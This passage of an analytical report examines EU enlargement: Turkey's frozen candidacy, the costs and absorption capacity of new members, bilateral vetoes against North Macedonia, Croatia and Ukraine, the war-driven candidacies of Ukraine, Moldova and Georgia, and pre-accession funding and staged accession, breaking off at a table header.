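Many Turks who oppose Erdoğan want the candidacy to continue, including Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, who has been in prison since March 2025. İmamoğlu has written that the EU would weaken its support for democratic change in Turkey if it disengaged. The Kurdish politician Selahattin Demirtaş wants the talks themselves to resume because he thinks they could prompt reform. The Centre for European Reform argues that ending the candidacy would undercut pro-Western Turks, and that Erdoğan's successor might want to use it. The European Parliament backed both candidate status and the freeze by 381 votes to 107, with 171 abstentions.

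Erdoğan's government benefits from the stalemate too. It can tell voters who want membership that it has never given up the goal, and blame the EU for the delay. It also kept some pre-accession aid after 2018, according to Vocal Europe. Ending the talks would unsettle investors, since the EU is Turkey's main source of foreign investment and its largest trading partner, with trade exceeding €210 billion in 2024. While the talks are frozen, the EU can't demand much in return. In 2025 Turkey aligned itself with only 4% of the EU's foreign policy positions, by far the lowest share of any candidate.

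The arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. When the EU signs a trade deal with another country, that country's goods can enter Turkey through the customs union, but Turkish exporters gain no matching access. Turkey wants to renegotiate this, but the ministers' 2018 decision stopped work on it. The EU has little left to withhold from Turkey and depends on it to hold back migrants. The European Parliament complained in June that other EU institutions and many governments had said little about the erosion of the rule of law in Turkey. Their dependence on Turkish cooperation is a likely reason.

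### The Commission's verdict in November 2026

The Commission has had much to criticise in the past year. In May 2026 a court removed the elected leadership of Turkey's main opposition party, and three days later riot police stormed its headquarters to enforce the ruling. Between the local elections of March 2024 and June 2026, the authorities arrested and removed at least 39 opposition mayors.

The Commission's report of 4 November found that the gap between Turkey's stated aim of joining and its backsliding on the political criteria "has widened further". The causes of the 2018 standstill "remain unaddressed", according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey says EU comments on its rights record, judiciary are 'prejudiced, unfair'* (2026). Euronews' *Yeni AB genişleme yaklaşımı Türkiye, Sırbistan ve Gürcistan'ı zorluyor* (2026) grouped Turkey with Serbia and Georgia as candidates that are backsliding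 on democracy and give little support to EU foreign policy. Meireles reported that the Commission still called Turkey a key partner.

Turkey's foreign ministry replied the same day with *Regarding the European Commission's 2026 Report on Türkiye* (2026). It rejected the criticism of Turkey's courts and rights record as unfounded, and welcomed the passages on the country's economy and role in European defence. It also asked the EU to modernise the customs union and to take "concrete decisions" that would strengthen Turkey's prospect of membership.

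## What happens when the EU's own members are not ready to enlarge?

Turkey's talks stalled partly because Cyprus and France raised objections that no reform of Turkey's courts or economy could have met. Smaller candidates with better records have stalled for similar reasons, sometimes because existing members doubted that the EU could cope with another country and sometimes because one member had a quarrel with the candidate. A candidate can therefore do what the Commission asks and still make no progress.

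### What absorption capacity covers

The 1993 Copenhagen conclusions set out the conditions for candidates, then mention the EU's capacity to absorb new members in a separate sentence, with no test attached. In 2006 the Commission renamed this "integration capacity" and said it meant whether the EU's institutions, policies and budget would still work after an enlargement.

For the institutions, the worry is mostly about seats and votes. The treaty caps the European Parliament at 751 members, and it now has 720. Ukraine had a somewhat larger population before the war than Poland, which has 53 seats, so Ukraine's seats would fill the 31 vacant ones and take some from existing members. In the Council, a large new member reduces the weight of every other member's vote, and wherever unanimity applies, each new member adds another veto. The European Commission (2026) told the Parliament that in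 a larger EU a few governments, or only one, would be more likely to block decisions.

In 2017 the political scientist Dimiter Toshkov reviewed research on the 2004 enlargement and found little sign that it had slowed EU law-making. But ministers pass most laws by qualified majority, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán obstructed decisions mainly in areas such as foreign policy, where one government can veto them.

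A candidate like Montenegro can reform its own courts, but it has no control over the EU's farm policy and can't persuade Germany to give up seats. It can at most offer to accept worse terms.

### What would new members cost?

The EU spends €55 billion a year on farm support, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s path into the EU may come with a catch* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Another large share of the budget, cohesion funding, goes to poorer regions. All the candidates are poorer than the average member, and Ukraine has an enormous farm sector.

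Admitting the Western Balkans would cost the EU little. CEP's *What does the Western Balkans cost me?* (2025) puts the net cost at €3.92 per head a year, or roughly €1.8 billion in total. CEP is based in Belgrade and favours enlargement, but the figure is plausible because the region has fewer than 20 million people.

Ukraine would be especially expensive to admit. The Council's secretariat estimated internally that Ukraine would receive about €186 billion over seven years if it joined under unchanged rules, the Financial Times reported in October 2023. The secretariat also estimated that admitting all nine candidates other than Turkey would cut existing members' farm subsidies by about a fifth.

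The rules usually change, though. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the ten countries that joined in 2004 had more than 74 million people and were much poorer than the existing members. Cohesion spending still stayed at around 0.45% of the EU's national income, and farming's share of the budget fell. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, by contrast, the budget grew. Rubio (2024), in *EU enlargement and pre-accession assistance in the next MFF*, says nobody can estimate the cost precisely until accession talks end, presumably because the two sides are still negotiating how quickly payments will rise.

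Keeping candidates waiting costs money too. CEPS estimates the EU's pre-accession and emergency financial support at about €99.4 billion for 2021 to 2027, although part of that is loans. The EU can probably afford to enlarge, then, but its members would have to agree on who receives less EU money. Farmers' votes in national elections could make that difficult for the Polish and French governments.

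### North Macedonia and three vetoes

North Macedonia, then called Macedonia, became a candidate in December 2005, and from 2009 the Commission repeatedly recommended opening accession talks. Greece refused because it has a region called Macedonia and saw the country's name as a claim on Greek territory and history. In 2011 the International Court of Justice ruled by 15 votes to one that Greece had broken a 1995 agreement by objecting to the country's entry into NATO over the name. Greece continued to object to the country's entry into both NATO and the EU.

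In June 2018 the two governments signed the Prespa agreement, under which the country would become North Macedonia and Greece would stop objecting. In a referendum that September, more than 90% of voters approved the agreement, but turnout was only about 37% after opponents called for a boycott. The government then won 81 votes in the 120-seat parliament to amend the constitution, one more than it needed. The new name took effect in February 2019.

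That October, French president Emmanuel Macron refused to let the talks start. He argued that the EU should first reform itself and its accession procedure. Denmark and the Netherlands had doubts about Albania, which was also waiting to start talks, but only France opposed talks with North Macedonia. Prime Minister Zoran Zaev, who had staked his career on the name change, called an early election. France relented in March 2020, after the Commission produced the new methodology.

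Bulgaria then blocked the negotiating framework in November 2020, because it regards Macedonian as a form of Bulgarian and objected to how North Macedonia taught the two countries' shared history. France brokered a compromise in 2022. Talks formally began that July, but no cluster would open until North Macedonia added Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. In the 2021 census, 3,504 of its 1.8 million residents declared themselves Bulgarian.

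Parliament accepted the compromise, but in November 2026 it had still not passed the amendments, which need 80 votes. The party that came to power in 2024 had campaigned against the deal and wants a guarantee that Bulgaria will not follow this demand with another. That is reasonable given what happened after the name change, although refusing to pass the amendments is also popular with the party's voters.

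Meanwhile the EU let Albania go ahead without North Macedonia in 2024. North Macedonia was also not among the four countries that received accession roadmaps in November 2026, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). Even the dispute with Greece is not quite over. According to HuffPost Greece, the Commission noted in its latest report that some North Macedonian officials were not keeping to the Prespa agreement.

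Bulgaria's demand began as one member's grievance, but all the members have since written it into the EU's official position. The Commission can now accurately report that North Macedonia has not done what it promised, so anyone who reads only the annual reports will conclude that the country is slow to reform.

### Slovenia, Croatia, Hungary and Ukraine

Slovenia and Croatia never agreed on their border after Yugoslavia broke up. They mainly disputed the Bay of Piran, Slovenia's outlet to the Adriatic. In December 2008 Slovenia, an EU member since 2004, stopped Croatia from opening several chapters of its accession talks because it thought Croatia's documents prejudged the border. It lifted the block the following autumn, when the two prime ministers agreed to let an arbitration tribunal decide the border.

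Hungary let Ukraine's talks open formally in June 2024, then blocked further progress. Orbán's government complained about the rights of the Hungarian minority in western Ukraine, and also opposed Ukrainian membership in general. Moldova had no such dispute with Hungary, but the EU was moving the two countries forward together, so it waited as well. The New Union Post's *EU enlargement and reforms to feature at the next European Council* (2026) records that both advanced in June 2026 after a two-year stall, by which time Orbán was out of office.

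| Candidate | Blocked by | Period | Subject | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | Greece | 2009–2018 | The country's name | The candidate changed its name |
| North Macedonia | France | 2019–2020 | The EU's accession procedure and internal reform | The Commission rewrote the procedure |
| North Macedonia | Bulgaria | Since 2020 | Language, history and a minority | Not resolved |
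| Croatia | Slovenia | 2008–2009 | The border | An agreement to arbitrate |
| Ukraine (and Moldova) | Hungary | 2024–2026 | Minority rights, and opposition to Ukraine's entry | A change of government in Hungary |

None of these blocks ended because the candidate had improved its courts or its economy.

### Reform and public support after a block

In *Enlargement on Hold*, Džankić, Bonomi and colleagues compare the Western Balkans with the countries that joined in 2004. Most of the earlier group finished negotiations in 2002, five years after the summit that announced their talks. They had a realistic timetable, and the process kept moving. Apart from Croatia, no Western Balkan country has had a clear date for finishing. Vetoes and bilateral disputes made progress unpredictable, and Džankić and colleagues argue that this left governments with very little incentive to meet the EU's conditions.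 They think the damage was worst in democracy and the rule of law, where reform threatens the people in power, as the external incentives model would predict.

A comparison between regions can't isolate the effect of the vetoes, because the Western Balkans had also been through wars and started their transition to democracy about a decade later. The ups and downs of North Macedonia's own reforms during the name dispute are more convincing evidence.

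There is less evidence on public support. Džankić and colleagues describe widespread disillusionment with EU membership in the region, and North Macedonia's elections are consistent with this. The Social Democrats, who had changed the country's name and accepted the Bulgarian compromise, led a coalition that won 46 seats in 2020, but they won only 18 in 2024. Voters were also angry about corruption, so the EU was not solely to blame. The name change had brought one reward, NATO membership in March 2020, but politicians in Skopje who are now considering another concession to a neighbour know that the Social Democrats lost heavily after making the last ones.

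### The case for keeping the veto

The EU has no procedure for expelling a member, so a government that admits a country will share money, courts and law-making with it for decades. That government still has to win ratification at home. If the other members overrule it for ten years, it may refuse at the end, when the candidate has much more to lose.

The veto also protects small members, because a candidate has far less reason to settle a dispute once it has joined. Slovenia's experience supports this. In 2017, four years after Croatia joined, the arbitration tribunal gave Slovenia most of the bay, and Croatia refused to apply the ruling. Croatia had withdrawn from the arbitration in 2015, after leaked recordings showed that Slovenia's arbitrator had secretly discussed the case with a Slovenian official. Croatia had a real grievance, but it could also ignore the ruling without risking its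 accession.

A lone objector is sometimes right. The Netherlands long held up Serbia's association agreement because Ratko Mladić was still free, even though other governments were inclined to drop the matter.

These are good reasons to let members veto admission, but much weaker reasons to let them veto each of the dozens of steps before it, where a neighbour can demand a new concession every time.

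### Majority votes on the intermediate steps

Requiring unanimity at every step makes a block much more likely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the 27 governments has a one in a thousand chance of blocking any given decision, and that these chances are independent. Opening clusters and closing chapters takes 39 decisions, so a candidate needs 27 × 39 = 1,053 separate acts of consent. Its chance of getting all of them is 0.999^1053, or about 35%. If only the final decision required unanimity, the chance would be about 97%.

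In practice, vetoes are not independent, because they come mostly from neighbours and from governments facing an election. A determined neighbour could still veto accession at the end, in which case majority voting on the earlier steps would only have delayed the veto. But the candidate would have received rewards along the way, and a government would find it harder to defend rejecting a country that has completed every step than quietly holding up chapter 16.

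The Commission's proposal covers the opening of clusters and other intermediate steps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). A majority vote on those steps would have overruled Slovenia in 2008 and Hungary in 2024, since both were nearly alone. It is less clear that majority voting would have helped North Macedonia. Greece, France and Bulgaria all blocked it before its talks had begun, and all 27 governments have now accepted the demand for a constitutional amendment as a condition. To help the country now, ministers would have to drop that condition as well as change the voting rule.

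### Could a court settle the disputes?

Another proposal is to send bilateral disputes to a court or arbitrators and let the accession talks continue in the meantime. This got Croatia's talks moving again, but the later trouble suggests that both sides should have to carry out the ruling before the candidate joins, while it can still be refused membership.

The 2011 judgment against Greece had no effect on the blockade because nobody could make a sitting member comply. An arbitration scheme would therefore have to bind the member as well as the candidate, for example by taking away the member's right to raise the dispute again in the accession talks. Some disputes also don't suit arbitration. A tribunal that can draw a border across a bay can hardly rule on whether Macedonian is a separate language from Bulgarian.

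### Reform first or enlargement first?

*Sailing on High Seas* (2023), a report by twelve experts appointed by the French and German governments, recommended that the EU be ready to enlarge by 2030. It called for qualified majority voting in nearly all remaining policy areas before the next enlargement, with a safety net for governments that see a vital national interest at stake. To reassure smaller members, it proposed changing the voting threshold to 60% of states representing 60% of the population. It also proposed keeping the European Parliament's 751-seat cap and either shrinking the Commission or ranking its members.

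The argument for reforming before enlarging is that every country that joins gains a veto over later treaty changes, so governments that want majority voting should secure it while only 27 members have to agree. But treaty change needs unanimity and ratification in every member state, so a candidate that has to wait for it may never join.

The 2004 enlargement supports admitting new members before completing internal reform. The EU made only modest changes beforehand, in the Treaty of Nice, and carried out its larger reform, the Lisbon Treaty, in 2009 with 27 members. That reform took years longer than planned, but the voters who rejected it or its predecessor were in France, the Netherlands and Ireland, not in the new member states. Reform after enlargement may be harder this time because governments have already given up most of the vetoes they were willing to lose.

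The Commission has sided with those who would not wait for a new treaty. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised reviews of the EU's own readiness. A Commission communication the following March, *Legal provisions of COM(2024)146* (2024), set out four areas to examine: values, policies, budget and governance. The Commission then postponed the reviews at least twice in 2025, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council invites the Commission to present pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2025). It published them on 6 October 2026.

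The reviews conclude that the EU can take in more members under the existing treaties, with any further arrangements written into accession treaties. The Commission also suggests using "passerelle" clauses for sanctions, tax fraud and some energy taxes. These clauses let governments move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without rewriting the treaty, but the Robert Schuman Foundation notes that even a narrow use of them first requires a unanimous decision. The package also includes stronger safeguards against new members that backslide.

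The Commission says its proposed 2028–2034 budget could accommodate new members and still pay for existing priorities. For Ukraine, it proposes to "significantly limit" both financial support and market access for sensitive farm products. Euronews' *Brussels eyes agricultural carve-outs from Ukraine's EU membership* (2026) describes this in stronger terms, as keeping Ukrainian farm products out of the EU market and denying Ukrainian farmers EU funding, even after Ukraine joins. Meduza reports that the aim is to reassure members including Poland, France and Italy.

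Where absorption capacity is most in doubt, the Commission would change what the newcomer receives and leave the EU's farm policy largely alone. That makes membership less valuable to Ukraine, but it could still strengthen the incentive to reform. For a candidate, a reward worth 100 with a 50% chance of arriving has an expected value of 50, while a reward worth 80 with an 80% chance has an expected value of 64. Ukraine is better off under this bargain only if the members actually become more willing to admit it.

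Sabourin and Gianesello, in *'Preparing for a wider EU' is only half the challenge for Ukraine*, welcome the package as long overdue but think it only partly addresses the problems Ukraine's entry would raise. Many governments are still hesitant. France, Germany and the Netherlands have opposed rapid enlargement because they fear that a new member could change government and start blocking decisions as Hungary did, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026), which cites Politico. EU leaders discussed the reviews at the October summit, but their conclusions gave no sign of a new approach, even for Montenegro, The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) reported.

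## What changed when war gave Ukraine and Moldova candidate status?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 made EU member states move faster than they ever had for the Western Balkans, at least at first. Ukraine applied four days later, and Moldova and Georgia followed in early March. On 23 June EU leaders made Ukraine and Moldova candidates. Several member governments had previously ruled out any enlargement to the east, according to *Ukraine and Moldova open the first EU negotiations cluster* (2026), a note from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM. Kochenov and Basheska agree with Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, that Ukraine would never have become a candidate without the Russian attack.

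### Four months to candidate status, four years to the first cluster

| Step | Ukraine | Moldova | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 28 February 2022 | 3 March 2022 | 3 March 2022 |
| Candidate status | 23 June 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 14 December 2023 |
| EU leaders decide to open talks | 14 December 2023 | 14 December 2023 | No decision |
| Talks formally open | 25 June 2024 | 25 June 2024 | No talks |
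| First cluster opens | 15 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | None |
| Clusters open by 4 November 2026 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The EU had planned to open Ukraine's first cluster in the first half of 2025, but Hungary's veto delayed it, and Moldova's with it. *Ukraine and Moldova launch EU accession negotiations* (2026), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research centre on eastern Europe, reports that the Commission partly got round the veto in December 2025 and March 2026 by giving both countries the benchmarks for closing all six clusters. This let them start changing their laws before any cluster had opened. Both governments therefore knew which reforms to make, but had to make them without the usual reward of visible progress in the talks.

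Hungary lifted its veto after Ukraine's government approved an agreement on the Hungarian minority on 12 June 2026, and the fundamentals cluster opened three days later. Enlargement commissioner Marta Kos expected the other five clusters to open in July, but only external relations did (European Western Balkans, *Ukraine and Moldova open Cluster 6 on external relations with the EU*, 2026). The internal market and competitiveness clusters opened on 13 October, according to the Council of the EU and The Brussels Times' *Moldova's EU accession talks expand with focus on market reforms and growth* (2026). The clusters on the environment and agriculture remained unopened.

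The war sped up the granting of candidate status, the step that committed the member states to the least. Each later step still needed the approval of all 27 governments and took about as long as it had for other candidates.

### Status first, conditions afterwards

The EU usually asks for reforms before it makes a country a candidate. Albania applied in 2009 and became a candidate only in 2014, after the Commission told it to finish work on its courts, its civil service and its parliament's rules. Ukraine and Moldova became candidates first, on the understanding that they would then carry out reforms, seven for Ukraine and nine for Moldova. Ukraine's reforms covered the selection of judges, high-level corruption, money laundering, oligarchs, the media and national minorities.

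The Copenhagen criteria are conditions for joining the EU, not for becoming a candidate, so the EU did not waive any of them. It moved the test to the next step, the opening of talks. That test was fairly lenient, since the Commission recommended opening talks in November 2023, when it considered four of Ukraine's seven reforms and six of Moldova's nine complete. It asked both countries to do more before the member states adopted the negotiating frameworks, and in June 2024 it said they had done enough.

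Still, the lists had an effect. The Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO), which prosecutes senior officials, had lacked a permanent head since August 2020. One applicant came top in the selection contest in December 2021, but the selection panel put off confirming him for months. Filling the post was on the EU's list, and he took office in July 2022, five weeks after Ukraine became a candidate. In 2023 Ukraine also restored the commission that selects judges, which had not functioned since 2019. Although the EU had granted the status early, the government still completed reforms it had delayed for years, probably because accession talks had yet to open.

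### The attempt to control the anti-corruption bodies

SAPO works with the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), which investigates the same kind of suspects. Ukraine created both after its 2014 revolution and kept them separate from the ordinary prosecution service, whose head is a political appointee. In one of its early reports on Ukraine as a candidate, the Commission said the country had made "some progress" against corruption and had made both bodies more independent, according to Ukrinform's *European Commission recommends Ukraine to improve track-record on investigations of corruption cases*.

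On 22 July 2025 parliament rushed through a law that put both bodies under the prosecutor general, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed it that night. The Commission later found that the law had dismantled essential safeguards, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Limited progress in the fight against corruption*. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, the first large protests against the government since the invasion, and EU leaders objected publicly. On 31 July parliament restored the two bodies' independence by 331 votes to none.

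In its report that autumn, the Commission attributed the reversal to "public protests and international reaction", as quoted in *The European Commission*, a notice from EUACI, an EU-funded anti-corruption programme. We can't separate the effects of the two. Many protesters wanted to join the EU and saw the law as a threat to that, and the government depended on European money to pay its bills. But the EU could hardly have threatened to stop the accession talks, since Hungary had already stopped them. The protests and the money probably mattered more than the candidacy itself.

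In November 2025, NABU detectives exposed an alleged kickback scheme worth about $100 million at the state nuclear power company. The suspects included a former business partner of the president. Two ministers lost their jobs, and the president's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home. The case showed what the government had stood to lose from NABU's work. The external incentives model predicts that governments will resist reforms that threaten them in this way.

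Ukraine did much better where reform threatened nobody in government. According to NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, the foreign minister said Ukraine had aligned itself with 99% of the EU's foreign policy statements. But Ukraine would presumably have supported sanctions on Russia anyway, since the two countries are at war.

### Did the Commission grade Ukraine too gently?

After the July 2025 law, the Commission lowered its assessment of Ukraine's work against corruption to "limited progress". It also wrote that growing pressure on anti-corruption agencies and campaigners cast doubt on Ukraine's commitment. But its overall verdict was positive, and Transparency International Ukraine wrote in *TI Ukraine’s in-depth analysis of the EU Enlargement Report on Ukraine 2025* that it had expected harsher criticism. The group had campaigned against the law, so it was not neutral, but it also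 had more reason than most to want Ukraine to join the EU.

The 2026 assessment raises similar doubts. OSW found that by June Ukraine had completed only about 15% of the ten priority actions it had agreed with Kos for the year. In November the Commission removed a mention of slowing reforms from its enlargement package, according to Stepanenko of Radio Svoboda. An EU official told reporters that the assessment was positive but Ukraine needed to speed up. The Commission may have thought the wording unfair to a parliament working under bombardment, but other candidates could reasonably suspect that it spared Ukraine the criticism because of the war.

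War also makes some conditions impossible to check. Ukraine cannot hold national elections under martial law, so nobody can test whether power would change hands peacefully. The Kyiv Independent reported that the Commission, in a draft of its 2025 report, called the wartime limits on rights "overall proportionate". Kochenov and Basheska accept Ukraine as a suitable member only on the assumption that it will hold regular elections and strictly respect the rule of law after the war.

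### Moldova's easier and slower reforms

Moldova's governing party, the pro-European PAS, won power in 2021, before the invasion, on a promise to clean up the courts, and it wanted much of what the EU asked for. Moldova's parliament prioritizes bills that align national law with the acquis, and The Brussels Times reports that the Commission found further progress on the rule of law in 2026.

Some reforms have been slow despite goodwill. Moldova is vetting its judges and prosecutors for integrity, and in October 2025 it moved the deadline from the end of that year to the end of 2026. It also needs to merge many of its roughly 850 small municipalities, most of which lack staff and money. Mergers are unpopular with voters, and the governing party cannot count on a large pro-European majority. In October 2024, a referendum on writing EU membership into the constitution passed by less than one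 percentage point.

Xinhua's *EU sets out accession roadmaps, urges Ukraine to accelerate reforms* (2026) gives early 2028 as Moldova's target for finishing talks. No member state opposes its entry, and its farm sector is too small to worry French or Polish farmers. The main obstacle is Transnistria, a breakaway region with about 1,500 Russian troops. PISM notes that the EU does not require Moldova to regain the region before joining, but OSW thinks it highly unlikely that all 27 governments would admit a country in that position. Both can be right, because governments can consider more than the official conditions when deciding whether to ratify a treaty.

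### How Georgia moved away from the EU

In June 2022 EU leaders told Georgia that it had to deal with twelve priorities before it could become a candidate, which was closer to the usual order. One was to reduce the influence of oligarchs. Bidzina Ivanishvili, the country's richest man, founded the governing party, Georgian Dream, and is widely thought to control it. By November 2023 the Commission counted three of the twelve priorities as complete. EU leaders made Georgia a candidate a month later anyway, on the understanding that it would take nine further steps.

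In March 2023, while Georgia was still waiting for candidate status, Georgian Dream withdrew a bill on "foreign agents" after two nights of protest. It brought the bill back in April 2024, less than four months after Georgia received the status, and passed it despite much larger protests. The law makes media outlets and associations register as serving a foreign power if they get more than 20% of their money from abroad. In June 2024, EU leaders declared the accession process halted. That November, after a disputed election, the prime minister announced that Georgia would not seek to open talks before the end of 2028.

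The two attempts at the same law are weaker evidence than they seem that the EU gave up its leverage when it granted the status. The EU could still offer to open talks, and its officials warned that the law would put that at risk. The 2024 attempt also came six months before an election, when a party might well want to weaken groups that monitor the vote. Withholding the status longer might have delayed the law, but on this evidence I doubt it would have changed the party's aims.

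Since then the Georgian government has gone further. In its latest report, the Commission found that most opposition leaders are "either facing criminal charges, in exile or imprisoned", as quoted in The Messenger's *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026). The authorities have also asked the Constitutional Court to ban major opposition parties. The Commission has called Georgia a candidate "in name only" since 2025. The EU has suspended visa-free travel for holders of Georgian diplomatic and service passports, and the Commission warned that wider restrictions could follow.

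Georgia's foreign ministry rejects this account. According to The Messenger's *Foreign Ministry Says European Commission Report Fuels 'Anti-Georgian' Narratives* (2026), it objects to the charge of "state capture" against a government with a large electoral mandate, and complains that the EU suspended the regular meetings at which Georgia could have corrected the Commission's errors. The complaint about meetings has some merit, because the EU now has fewer ways to influence officials in Tbilisi, but it does not explain why so many opposition leaders are in prison.

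### Why did Ukraine reverse course when Georgia did not?

Public opinion does not explain the difference. Georgians have supported EU membership by large majorities for years, while Moldovans are almost evenly divided.

The governments' dependence on the EU explains more. Ukraine relies entirely on outside financing during the war, so Zelenskyy could not risk a long quarrel with the countries that provide it. Georgia's economy, by contrast, grew by 7.5%, according to the Commission's latest report. The invasion also made membership more valuable to Ukraine's leaders, while Georgian Dream used it as a reason to keep its distance, telling voters that closer ties with the West could drag them into a war with Russia.

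The governing parties also had different things to lose. PAS had built its support on the reforms that the EU wanted. Zelenskyy's circle had reason to fear NABU, but he could give way and remain president. Georgian Dream could have lost power if it had accepted independent courts, free media and less influence for its founder. Three countries are too few to say which factor mattered most, but in both Ukraine and Georgia the government resisted reforms that threatened the people in power. Ukraine's government gave way when protesters and foreign donors objected at the same time.

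### Should security count?

Supporters of faster accession argue that leaving Ukraine and Moldova outside the EU would invite further Russian pressure. "The future security architecture of our continent is unimaginable without Ukraine," Kos said in July, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unlocks foreign policy part of EU membership process*. The EEAS notice quotes the Cypriot minister who chaired the June conference as calling enlargement a strategic investment in a stronger Europe. Another argument for speed is that governments may not stay willing. Kochenov and Basheska point out that the EU promised membership to the Western Balkans after the wars there and lost interest once the region was calm.

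Critics worry that candidates will conclude that compliance is optional. PISM warns that Ukrainians may come to see membership as a political entitlement for defending Europe, and that their leaders may then lobby member states instead of reforming. The president's office has already argued that Ukraine's military expertise, especially with drones, should compensate for unfinished reforms and justify a fast track.

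The compliance inequality helps show when each side is right. Suppose security concerns raise a country's chance of entry from 0.5 to 0.8 if it reforms, and from 0.1 to 0.5 if it doesn't. Reform then adds 0.3 to the chance of entry instead of 0.4, so the incentive to reform weakens unless the value of membership rises by more than a third. For a country under invasion, it may well have.

The danger is greater for candidates that are not at war. Bosnia and Herzegovina had been working on 14 priorities since 2019 and had completed few of them when EU leaders made it a candidate in December 2022, partly because leaving it behind Ukraine and Moldova looked awkward. Bosnia could see that it was now more likely to advance without reform, while membership had become much less valuable to it than to Ukraine. It has since disengaged from the accession process.

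Candidate status is fairly safe to grant early because the EU can halt the process there, as it has with Georgia. Full membership is riskier because the EU cannot expel a member. Kyiv Post's *Brussels Praises Ukraine’s EU Progress, But Warns Reforms Must Accelerate* reports that in 2025 the Commission considered Ukraine's 2028 target achievable only with faster reform, above all on the rule of law. If the member states waived the reform requirement for security reasons, they would have little left to withhold the next time a Ukrainian government tried to take control of NABU, the country's anti-corruption bureau.

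## Do money and partial access before membership work as incentives?

Candidates get membership all at once, usually after a long wait. To keep them interested, the EU gives them money and access to some of its programmes, markets and meetings before they join.

### How early payment changes the bargain

The compliance inequality gives a sense of how much timing matters. In the earlier example, a government facing a cost of 30 and a reward of 100 after ten years would reform only if it put its chance of admission above 0.86. Suppose the EU pays the same 100 in four equal parts instead, after 1, 4, 7 and 10 years. At the same yearly discount factor of 0.9, the parts are worth

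25 × (0.9 + 0.656 + 0.478 + 0.349) ≈ 59.6

to the government today. It now complies if it puts the chance of being paid above 30 ÷ 59.6, or about 0.50. The total reward is no bigger, and the last part arrives no sooner.

This treats all four parts as equally doubtful, which is too pessimistic about the early ones, because a grant does not need ratification by all 27 member states. A government certain of receiving the first three parts would value them at about 51 today, more than the cost of 30, so it would start reforming even if it never expected to join.

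### What the EU pays before membership

The EU funds countries before membership mainly through the Instrument for Pre-accession Assistance (IPA). *Template 2.0 for Staged Accession to the EU* (Mihajlović, Blockmans and colleagues, 2023) compares what the six Western Balkan countries receive from the IPA with what they would receive as members, after subtracting their own payments into the EU budget.

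| Country | Pre-accession aid (€ billion a year) | Net receipts as a member (€ billion a year) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 0.11 | 0.57 | About 5 times |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 0.08 | 0.71 | About 9 times |
| Kosovo | 0.08 | 0.30 | About 4 times |
| Montenegro | 0.04 | 0.14 | About 3.5 times |
| North Macedonia | 0.09 | 0.45 | About 5 times |
| Serbia | 0.20 | 1.59 | About 8 times |
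| All six | 0.60 | 3.76 | About 6 times |

These estimates are rough, and the total is about twice the net figure published in 2025 by CEP, one of the two think tanks behind the paper. But on either figure, most of the money comes only after entry. Mihajlović and colleagues report that transfers to the region have been up to 11 times lower than those to neighbouring member states, which has widened the gap between the region and those states.

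The table also allows a crude test of how much money matters. Montenegro is the furthest ahead, although it would see the smallest increase. If money decided the matter, the keenest reformers would be Bosnia and Serbia, which would see the largest increases. Six countries with very different disputes and histories are too few to settle the question, but money is evidently not the main reason some are further ahead than others.

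Part of the aid is budget support, which the EU has used in the region since 2014. It pays governments according to their performance on large reforms, such as the management of public finances and the civil service. Mihajlović and colleagues think the Commission has concentrated on these reforms and neglected to prepare candidates to manage the much larger funds they would get as members. They propose splitting the aid into one line that pays for reforms achieved and another that finances investment programmes the candidate manages itself. The second line would provide small sums for three years and larger ones for the next four.

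In May 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a growth plan for the Western Balkans that included more pre-accession money. In June the Commission proposed the Ukraine Facility, worth €50 billion from 2024 to 2027, with €17 billion in grants and €33 billion in loans. That averages €12.5 billion a year, about 20 times what the six Western Balkan countries were getting together. The comparison somewhat overstates how generous the Facility was, because Ukraine was at war, has more people than those six countries combined, and would have to repay two thirds of the money.

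### Withholding the money

Payments work as an incentive only if the EU is willing to stop them. The clearest case of it doing so is Kosovo. In June 2023 the head of the Commission's enlargement department told members of the European Parliament that the EU was suspending high-level meetings, the working groups under Kosovo's association agreement and the financing of EU programmes, and was not approving investment projects. Mihajlović and colleagues describe this as the first sign that the EU would use its power to reverse a candidate's progress. However, the EU was responding to a security crisis rather than to weak courts.

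Elsewhere the Commission had been reluctant to propose penalties, even where democratic institutions had serious problems. It had also been reluctant to record backsliding in its annual reports, and without a bad report there is no basis for cutting funding. As a result, some member governments and campaign groups openly questioned its objectivity.

Conditional money has worked best where a government needed it badly and could earn it with a single act. Serbia arrested Slobodan Milošević under an American aid deadline, and Ukraine quickly reversed course on its anti-corruption bodies in July 2025, though protests also helped in Ukraine.

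Building courts that will convict ministers takes years, so a payment on any single date can't cover the whole reform. A government can also pass the law that triggers a payment and then not enforce it, much as candidate countries failed to act on their promises about the Roma. Even a prompt, popular reward can fail outright, as the EU's offer of visa-free travel for Turkish citizens did.

The Western Balkans received aid through years in which their accession stagnated, but this is weak evidence that money does not work as an incentive, because the sums were small. Nobody has yet tested how these governments would respond to an offer of half the funds a member receives.

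### Four stages instead of one

Emerson, Lazarević and colleagues proposed roughly that in *A Template for Staged Accession to the EU* (2021). The think tanks CEP and CEPS wanted to replace the choice between "in" and "out" with four stages, each with its own entry test and benefits. Mihajlović and colleagues revised the model two years later. It turns the grades in the Commission's annual reports into numbers, from 1 for "early stage" to 5 for "well advanced".

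| Stage | Score needed to enter | Share of a member's funds, 2021 version | Share, 2023 version | Place in the EU institutions, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
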